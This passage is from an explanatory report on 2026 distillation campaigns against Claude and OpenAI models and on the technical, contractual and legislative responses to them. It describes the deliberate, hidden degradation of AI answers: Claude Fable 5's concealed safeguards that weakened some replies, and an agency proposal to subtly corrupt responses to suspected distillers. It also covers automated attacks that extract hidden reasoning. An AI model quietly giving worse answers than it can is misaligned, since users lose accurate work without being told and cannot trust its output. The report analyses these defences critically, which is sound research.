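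He was most dismissive of the evidence on DeepSeek, writing that 150,000 samples is "only scratching the surface as a substantive experiment" in language-model training. He expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspected a small team had done the work without most of the company knowing. The rubric grading could have supported a live reinforcement learning run, but he thought this extremely unlikely because the requests came from so many accounts.

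Lambert takes the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT data. He says this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, especially in an area where the developer has no training pipeline of its own.

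But he also points out that training on a teacher's outputs can unexpectedly make a student worse, so using them well is a research problem. He considers Claude Opus 4.6's agentic ability unmatched, yet the model was the worst of the four teachers in the later comparison for command-line agents.

His broader argument is that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts. The model being trained has to write these itself, so a rival can't buy them from Anthropic. DR Tulu fits this pattern, since nearly all its GPU hours went to reinforcement learning. The argument is weaker for tasks and grades, which a frontier model can supply while the rival's own model makes the attempts.

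Lambert sees APIs partly as a way for companies short of chips to get more computing. But Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting them would also limit distillation.

### How far 150,000 exchanges go

Lambert's word "samples" fits reasoning traces better than grades. The published experiments described earlier make it possible to judge each use separately. The table assumes that DeepSeek devoted all 150,000 exchanges to one use, so it overstates what any single use could have received:

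| Use | What 150,000 exchanges would cover |
|---|---|
| Reasoning traces for SFT | One eighth of OpenThoughts' 1.2 million solutions |
| Grading whole answers during RL | Nearly 12 times the 12,800 answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's run, or a third of the roughly 460,800 in Gunjal and colleagues' |
| Grading one criterion at a time during RL | About one and a half runs like Rao and Callison-Burch's, or 4 per cent of one like Gunjal and colleagues' |
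| Labels for training a separate grader | 40 times the 3,766 labels that Xie and colleagues used |

The numbers support Lambert on live grading. The published runs trained models with four or seven billion parameters, and DeepSeek's main models are far larger. A company training a model that size would probably grade many more answers than an academic group, so 150,000 exchanges might be enough for a trial but not a full run.

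The 150,000 exchanges would be plenty for training a separate grader. This method also avoids Lambert's objection about scattered accounts, because a training run doesn't have to wait for scores that are already stored. Anthropic's description of Claude as a reward model is compatible with either method. If the exchanges were used as reasoning traces, there would be too few to match the best published results, but s1 chose its thousand examples from a pool of only 59,000.

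The September figures have made this part of the debate out of date. At the newer rate of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, DeepSeek would have reached its February total in about four hours. Lambert had allowed for use that Anthropic hadn't detected. However, the newer total may include many forwarded customer requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the exchanges DeepSeek trained on.

Lambert's estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax may be too high. In agent work, each step is usually a separate request, and the replies are often short. SWE-Gym's successful runs averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per turn including the computer's output. At that rate, 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's SFT data. Newer models write more reasoning at each step, so the true figure could be much higher.

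Even so, it would be a large collection of agent runs. Moonshot and MiniMax would have obtained about 860,000 runs if each run took 19 exchanges, or about 270,000 if each took 60. The lower figure is still slightly more than Together AI generated for CoderForge. Together AI's runs greatly improved a Qwen model's coding, but they came from an open-weight teacher, so the two companies could have gained much of this improvement without Claude.

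Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figures with that claim and no comparison with a free teacher model.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and other technical signs, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It says metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Outsiders can look up those plans but can't inspect Anthropic's logs.

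The logs could show who sent a request and what Claude returned, but not whether the reply was used for training. An investigator would need the Chinese company's training data to determine that, and would also have to retrain the model without Claude's outputs to measure the benefit.

Outsiders can compare the finished models, but similar answers are weak evidence of copying because models also train on chatbot text found on web pages. If a company used Claude only as a grader, there might be no copied text to find.

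Newer accusations also lack published evidence. In October, The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express article *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* attributes the claim to people with direct knowledge of the matter. International Business Times UK notes that nobody has published account records, server logs or training data to support it.

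### Replies from the companies and China

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not yet responded publicly to the February accusations. None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

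Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses such claims as a pretext to contain Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which, as The Next Web points out, doesn't mean the government directed them.

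### American companies that trained on rivals' outputs

American developers have also trained on the outputs of other companies' models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to an OpenAI announcement described in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. His admission means outsiders don't have to rely on metadata, but it doesn't show how much xAI gained.

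Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5's weights, so this differs from using a closed model against its owner's terms. But if Moonshot did train Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, some of what Kimi K2.5 learned from them may have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines querying Claude.

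## How Anthropic and OpenAI now protect their models' reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the campaigns of 2026 mainly by making their models' reasoning harder to collect. Both companies already hid most of it from users. In the second half of the year, they added restrictions on how customers handle the encrypted reasoning, classifiers that detect attempts to extract it, and faster bans. According to the companies' own figures, rivals now get far less of it. But these measures do much less to stop rivals that want verdicts, tests or rubrics, because they don't need the reasoning.

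### Tying reasoning to a conversation and an account

Claude reasons before it answers, and Anthropic's API returns that reasoning to the customer as an encrypted record called a thinking block. The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that produced it, and returns an error if any of these have changed.

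This can break ordinary software. Suppose an agent is fixing the calendar program described earlier, and the agent's developer saves money by replacing a long file listing with a short summary partway through the run. The next request fails because Claude's earlier reasoning belongs to a conversation that contained the full listing. The developer can have the API drop the affected reasoning blocks instead, but Claude then continues without them. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and recommends it only until developers have updated their software. Anthropic also offers tools for summarizing old messages and for changing an agent's tools during a conversation, both still in beta. Customers who use Claude Code or the Claude app don't need to change anything.

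On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts.

Four of these models (Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) can use a thinking block only if it is sent from the account that created it or a linked one, such as another account in the same organization. The API drops blocks sent from any other account and continues without them. This protects private information in leaked transcripts and should also make purchased session logs less valuable. A buyer still gets the messages, tool calls and tool results, which are not encrypted.

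### Classifiers, bans and charges

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for blocking jailbreaks. In that system, a probe that needs little computation reads Claude's internal state during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The second classifier checks only a small part of the traffic, so the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required. The distillation classifier may work similarly.

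Anthropic gives its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks, as less than 0.1 per cent. That is low for a person chatting with Claude but matters more for an agent that sends many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent per request and errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a run of 60 requests would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058

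or about 6 per cent. In practice, errors probably cluster among customers whose work resembles distillation, so most developers would see fewer and a few would see many more.

Even a very accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 99 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests, ten for every attack. (The share of attacks here is invented.)

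These errors can now cost customers money. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude responds. It charges only when it estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1 per cent. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive.

Anthropic has also capped some users' activity and banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. It connects the accounts by looking for similar wording, shared payment methods and similarly timed requests. It says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic as a result.

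### What a 90 to 99 per cent reduction means

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens than before. It also called its new safeguards roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek points out that they don't come from an independent audit. Anthropic can measure extraction only on its own platform, so the reduction doesn't show whether distillers gave up or went to another provider. The figures presumably also omit any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognize.

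A follower that gets 90 per cent less reasoning doesn't necessarily lose as much of the benefit. If it used to collect a billion reasoning tokens, it would now get between 10 and 100 million, or 2,000 to 20,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each. Even 2,000 traces is twice as many as s1 used, although s1's were carefully selected.

In the earlier comparison of two models trained on R1's traces, each doubling of the data added about 1.7 points on AIME 2024. If the same rate applied here, a tenfold reduction in data would lower a follower's score by about 6 points and a hundredfold reduction by about 11. This estimate comes from only two models and a 30-problem test, but it suggests that the measures would substantially weaken a large campaign without making a small one useless.

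### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November, three days after presenting GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI also ties these models' reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if a customer changes an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after that message. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

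OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes several further protections. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning while still explaining their answers to people who have an ordinary reason to ask. Classifiers check incoming requests and outgoing text, including anything the model passes to a tool. OpenAI also looks for coordinated campaigns, bans whole networks of accounts and shares signs of abuse with other providers. It has taken action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

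To test the new protections, OpenAI had six models carry out automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9 | 0.9 |

At these rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average to recover the reasoning from one earlier request, instead of about two. To recover the reasoning from the current request, the average would rise from about four to 110. The extra attempts would also give OpenAI far more chances to notice the attacker's accounts and close them.

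This was an internal test, and an average can hide one attack that works much better than the others. The two columns also differ in both the models and the safeguards tested. OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, which could eventually make it easier to compare the safeguards themselves.

### A student trained without the hidden reasoning

OpenAI also studied how much a rival gains from the hidden reasoning. It was mainly concerned that a student model could learn skills useful for cyberattacks from harmless programming work and then use them without the teacher's safeguards.

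OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the teacher's answers, summaries of its reasoning, and its tool interactions, which are what customers normally see. The other also had access to the exact reasoning traces. Both versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

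After SFT, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After reinforcement learning, the result depended on how much computing each student could use to answer. OKDIARIO reports that the student with the exact traces was ahead only at the largest amount tested, and behind with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is more favourable to the traces, reporting that their advantage persisted at higher computing budgets.

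OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This seems reasonable, since an attacker with a valuable target could afford to let a model reason for a long time. But the study also suggests that a follower can learn much from visible output alone. After both students received the same further training, the one without the hidden traces won at at least one budget, which should not have happened if the traces were essential. The students trained on GPT-5.6-Luna's answers, described earlier, also benefited from reconstructed reasoning without seeing the original.

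The comparison doesn't show how much the visible output contributes, because some of both students' skill may have come from reinforcement learning or their shared pretraining. Measuring that contribution would require a third student trained on a free model's work.

### Altering responses to suspected distillers

A provider can also make the visible output less useful. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. A coding answer could contain a small error, for example, or leave out an important step.

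This has an advantage over a ban, because a distiller that doesn't notice the change will keep paying for poor data. But the agencies also say that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such measures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Coding answers are especially easy to check by running tests, as many followers already do.

A bigger problem is that the provider may wrongly suspect an honest customer. A customer who gets an error message knows something has gone wrong and can complain, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may put it into a product without noticing.

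For a related purpose, Anthropic had already built hidden safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that weakened some of its answers about developing frontier language models. After users objected in June, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The hidden safeguards applied to a subject, while the agencies recommend altering answers for particular suspects. Both approaches risk giving honest customers worse answers without telling them.

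Replacing the model openly causes problems too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes classifiers that flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. A follower, like anyone else, might collect the older model's answers by mistake.

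### Antidistillation sampling

Researchers have also tried to make reasoning traces that are useful to a reader but bad for training. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling (2025)*, and it changes how the teacher chooses each token. A language model normally draws its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has given to the possible tokens. With antidistillation sampling, the chance of choosing token x is proportional to

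exp[log p(x) / τ + λ × Δ(x)]

where p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, τ is the temperature (which controls how random the choice is), and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ(x) estimates how much worse a student would perform on other problems after training on that token. The provider can't examine the follower's model, so it calculates Δ using a substitute student of its own.

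Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher can continue a sentence with either "so" (70 per cent likely) or "hence" (30 per cent). "So" has no effect on a student (Δ = 0), while "hence" would harm one (Δ = 1). The chance of "hence" rises to 54 per cent with λ = 1 and to 90 per cent with λ = 3, though a reader would hardly notice either change.

Now suppose the teacher gives a correct digit a probability of 0.98 and a wrong digit 0.02, and the wrong digit has the same harmful effect on a student. The chance of a wrong digit rises to 5 per cent with λ = 1 and 29 per cent with λ = 3. A setting strong enough to ruin the training data can therefore ruin the answer too. The provider also has to run the substitute student alongside the teacher, which makes every response more expensive.

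The provider can avoid some of this damage by finishing the answer first and altering only the reasoning that the customer sees. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) study ways to rewrite a teacher's traces so that they are less useful for training. They also use the rewriting to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that could later help a provider show where a student's training data came from. Altering traces can also make them less useful to readers, as with another method, Defensive Output Generation, whose traces are very hard for users to follow.

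The earlier experiments with damaged traces suggest why spoiling a trace without readers noticing is difficult. Wrong answers removed only part of the benefit to a student model. Shuffling the steps removed all of it, but no customer would accept an explanation with its steps out of order.

Followers can also adapt to these defences. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a contest between a teacher that must remain useful to its customers and a student that responds to the teacher's defences. The student gives more weight to the most valuable examples. A defence that works against a student that learns equally from every example may therefore fail against one that selects its data, as most developers already do.

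Antidistillation sampling is also less relevant to companies that hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI could use it on the answers and summaries that customers see, but customers rely on that text being accurate.

### How well each defence works against each use

The published results concern the extraction of reasoning, so most of the comparison below is inference. The table marks which parts rest on evidence:

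| Use of the frontier model | Protecting the reasoning | Detecting linked accounts | Altering responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reasoning traces | Strong (evidence: companies' own figures) | Works at high volume (evidence: Anthropic's bans) | Can reduce training value, with a cost to readers (evidence: research on altered traces) |
| Answers and agent runs | Partial (evidence: OpenAI's study) | Works at high volume (evidence: reported campaigns) | Tests would catch many changes to code (inference) |
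| Verdicts for preference pairs | Almost none (inference) | Works at high volume (inference) | Adds wrong labels (inference) |
| Live grades | Almost none (inference) | Possible for long runs (inference) | Makes rewards less reliable (inference) |
| Tasks, tests and rubrics | Almost none (inference) | Works for bulk orders (inference) | Could do lasting damage if unnoticed (inference) |
| Comparing versions of a model | Almost none (inference) | Weak (inference) | Could reverse close results (inference) |

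Hiding the reasoning of a model used as a judge doesn't stop a rival developer from training on its verdicts, because the rival needs only the letter or number that the judge returns. It also doesn't protect unit tests or rubrics, because customers have to see them in full to use them.

Classifiers could in principle flag rivals' grading requests as well as attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Extraction attempts are unusual in themselves, but grading requests look much like any company's product tests, so they would be much harder to identify. A classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for extraction attempts would probably have a much higher rate for grading requests.

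Providers can partly overcome this difficulty by looking at many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's reports on DeepSeek and Zhipu suggest that grading can be detected when it is part of a large campaign. Outsiders can't check how much similar activity Anthropic missed.

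High volume alone proves little; Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks the campaigns reported in February were only a small part of the synthetic data that customers generate through American companies' APIs. The advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. These signs would help detect bulk collection of answers or tasks, but would be less useful for detecting a rival developer that makes modest use of an ordinary business account.

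Altering grades would hurt a follower more than hiding the reasoning does. Suppose that a provider reverses a share q of a judge's verdicts at random. A version of the follower's model that should win a share w of its comparisons would then appear to win

q + (1 − 2q) × w

If 20 per cent of the judge's verdicts are reversed (q = 0.2), a model that truly wins 55 per cent of comparisons (w = 0.55) appears to win 53 per cent. Its margin above an even split falls from five points to three, which sampling noise in a 500-prompt test could easily hide. In reinforcement learning, the same errors would sometimes reward bad answers and penalize good ones. But a follower could find the problem by checking the judge against answers it has already graded. The false verdicts could also lead a hospital testing a medical chatbot to make a dangerous decision if the provider mistook it for a distiller.

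A flawed test or rubric could do more damage than a flawed grade, because a follower may use it to grade dozens of attempts. A filter like AceCoder's would remove many deliberate errors from tests. It is harder to check whether a rubric has left out something important.

Low-volume use is probably the most serious gap. Xie and colleagues' probe needed verdicts on only 500 answers, and comparing two versions of a model on Arena-Hard takes about 2,000 judge calls. Anthropic's example involved tens of thousands of similar prompts. A provider seems unlikely to notice the probe or the comparison from volume alone, although neither company has reported testing this. Charging for blocked requests would not help, because none would have been blocked.

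RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. This seems to apply especially to grading, where a few dollars' worth of verdicts can be useful and the provider has no hidden text to protect.

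## What contracts and governments restrict

Where technical defences can't stop a rival from using a frontier model, the provider still has its contract with the customer. The large American providers all forbid customers to use their services to build competing models. Those contracts don't bind anyone who downloads a dataset or buys a transcript from somebody else, so some members of Congress want to add sanctions.

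### What the providers' terms cover

OpenAI forbids business customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services", apart from what it calls a Permitted Exception. It has a similar ban in its consumer terms, where it also forbids extracting output automatically, which would cover bulk collection through ChatGPT for any purpose.

Google restricts use of the service instead of the output, and doesn't allow customers to develop models that compete with Gemini's API. Anthropic's commercial terms rule out building a competing product or service with Claude, including by training a competing model. xAI also restricts competing uses, apparently in broader terms than OpenAI or Google. The table applies this wording to the main uses of a frontier model. The entries are readings of the terms and not court rulings:

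| Provider | Training on answers | Verdicts as rewards | Generating tasks | Evaluation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Covered, with a possible exception for private graders | Covered | Unclear |
| Google | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if it guides development |
| Anthropic | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered if it guides development |
| xAI | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Unclear |

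A verdict or unit test that a model generates is output, just as an essay is, and "develop" is broader than "train". Evaluation is harder to classify. A company that compares ten versions of its model and keeps the best one is developing a model in the ordinary sense, but one that tests a finished model once and publishes the score is not. OpenAI released HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as its standard grader, so it evidently expects other developers to pay to have GPT-4.1 grade their models.

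The word "compete" is also open to interpretation. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are general-purpose chat models like OpenAI's, but their developers give them away for research.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) contained a possible exception for graders, because they let customers use output to develop models that mainly categorize or classify data. The probe that Xie and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's verdicts is a classifier. If the current exception is the same, a rival developer could argue that OpenAI allows it to train such a probe. OpenAI could reply that using the probe to train a competing chatbot is still an indirect use of its output.

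### Why the terms are hard to enforce

Zephyr's developers used GPT-4 scores that Cui and colleagues had published, so they didn't have to buy them from OpenAI. A company that buys logs of other people's Claude sessions has likewise made no promise to Anthropic about those logs. A provider can sue the customer who leaked the data, if it can find them, but the text remains in circulation.

Copyright would apply to people who never agreed to a developer's terms as well as to its customers, but it may not cover model output. American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. A person who rewrites a chatbot's answer may own the changes, but a rival developer that collects raw reasoning traces makes no such changes.

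ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an archived copy with commentary, includes a clause under which the customer owns the output and OpenAI transfers its rights in it, "if any". That wording allows for the possibility that the output has no copyright. Even if an answer did have one, the customer would usually hold it, so OpenAI would have trouble suing a third party for copying the answer.

The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this weakens the contracts too. Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that is essentially about copying, and they expect courts to be less willing to enforce bans on competition than bans on harmful uses. As of 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order under such terms.

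Other laws are also poorly suited to these cases. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, notes that American prosecutors can rarely use computer-fraud law against people overseas. For a trade-secret claim, a provider has to connect the outputs a rival collected with what the rival's model can do. As described earlier, the finished model is weak evidence that the rival trained on copied answers, and may be no evidence that it used the provider's model for grading. A court could order an American defendant to hand over its training records, but a provider would have much more trouble getting them from a company in China.

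### OpenMathInstruct-1 and open licences

The terms do influence companies that want to comply with them. In 2024, NVIDIA wanted to release a large set of worked mathematics solutions that other companies could use commercially. The best existing sets came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms made commercial use of those sets doubtful. So for *OpenMathInstruct-1*, NVIDIA used Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights and a permissive licence, to write 1.8 million solutions. Mixtral was weaker than GPT-4, so NVIDIA relied on rejection sampling, with many attempts at each problem. Even so, its best student model was competitive with models trained on GPT-4's solutions.

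Open-weight licences have become more permissive. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not let developers use the models' output to improve other language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly permits distillation. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers QwQ-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, does not ban training on output.

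Such a licence settles matters only between the developer and the company that granted it. If Moonshot trained a Kimi model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, Moonshot's permission to use Kimi wouldn't resolve Anthropic's complaint, but Anthropic would have no contract with the developer using Kimi.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans from Michigan, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), is aimed at "model extraction attacks". It defines these as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

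- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to improve another model

The word "improve" probably covers grading, writing tasks and even choosing between versions. A lawyer could still argue that a one-letter verdict doesn't extract a capability.

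The government could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. It would not have to prove what happened to the outputs, which would avoid much of the difficulty of proving misuse from a finished model. Like the providers' own monitoring, this approach would work best against large campaigns. An honest software company that tests its product heavily before each release might also show several of these signs.

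Some of the conduct described earlier would fall outside the bill. Its definition depends on querying, so a company that only buys transcripts might escape it. Foreign resellers that knowingly sell access around a provider's location restrictions would still be covered, because the bill has a separate category for them. The sanctions apply only to foreign persons and entities, so they would not reach xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs. The bill protects only closed-source models, so it would not cover Moonshot's use of gpt-oss-20b.

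If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names. The president could then freeze their property in the United States. A committee of officials would also vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to buy American technology such as advanced chips. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks after the first assessment. The 2026 campaigns could therefore lead to frozen property without requiring a committee vote.

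The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved the bill on 22 April. In June, Huizenga offered almost the same text as an amendment to a larger bill, with the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. 虎嗅网 reported in July that the House had passed H.R. 8283, but other accounts mention only the committee's approval. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill.

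The direct effect of H.R. 8283 might be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031 and expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and entities. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a separate bill would have the government write such guidance. This could help smaller providers that lack Anthropic's or OpenAI's security teams.

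### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. In April, a House committee report called for the department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The administration promised a crackdown the same month.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration had held off adding these firms to the list to avoid friction with Beijing, although a panel of officials from several agencies had approved the move. By then the government had made no additions since the previous October. Philip Luck, a supply-chain researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Malay Mail (2026) that this was the longest gap in more than a decade.

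By mid-October, the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). On 23 November it listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba, the company that Anthropic accuses of the largest campaign against Claude. But *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that the stated reason was a risk of diverting advanced chips, which Alibaba denies doing, so the listing isn't a precedent for punishing distillation.

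Congress has also considered restricting the finished models. According to Zhou, a section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would stop the Defense Department from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. If it became law, American companies would have a reason to record which teacher models they used. Thinking Machines, for example, might have to show that Inkling is not "substantially" derived from Kimi K2.5.

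### The November chip rule

The main new restriction of late 2026 applies to computing power. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November and covers data centres outside China that rent advanced American chips to Chinese companies. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses chips and servers, not model outputs. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rule also removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, which was part of a framework the bureau had already decided not to enforce.

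A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Generating the OpenThoughts dataset took 22,000 H100 hours, or 29 hours on 760 chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on similar chips to train V3, or five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still do a lot of fine-tuning on rented chips, but pretraining a large model would be slow. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

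Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects defences against distillation to slow the smaller releases that depend on post-training, and limits on computing to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

The chip rule and the crackdown on distillation may already be having a combined effect. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These reports suggest Z.AI had come to rely on the outputs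 of American models, but some or all of the delay could come from the ordinary difficulty of training a model with about three trillion parameters.

### Whether the law should go further

Supporters of H.R. 8283 argue that closing accounts is too weak a penalty because a banned company can open new ones. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets China get around chip controls by copying American models instead of training its own. Lambert's point about how much computing reinforcement learning needs suggests that copying replaces less of that training than FDD Action claims. A better argument is that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards. OpenThinker3 did become less safe, but its teacher was an open-weight model, so restricting closed models would not have prevented this. Hansen argues that a wider lead over China would give American companies time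 to slow down and test their models properly, but the companies would have to choose to use the time that way.

Critics object mainly to the bill's reliance on private contracts. In the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, 何 (2026) notes that terms of service differ between companies and can change often. A provider could widen the conduct that exposes a foreign developer to sanctions by rewriting its terms. The report suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would cover the reported campaigns but not a researcher who only broke a contract. The report also calls for a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, since the government might otherwise rely on claims by that company's competitors. The bill protects providers' confidential information, so the public might see little of this evidence.

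The bill could also harm research. UltraFeedback came mainly from Tsinghua University, and American developers benefited from it. A similar Chinese project today could meet the bill's definition if its researchers got around a location restriction to have GPT score answers for training. The bill excludes work that follows the provider's terms or has its permission, but it has no general exemption for academic or safety research. Critics want Congress to add one.

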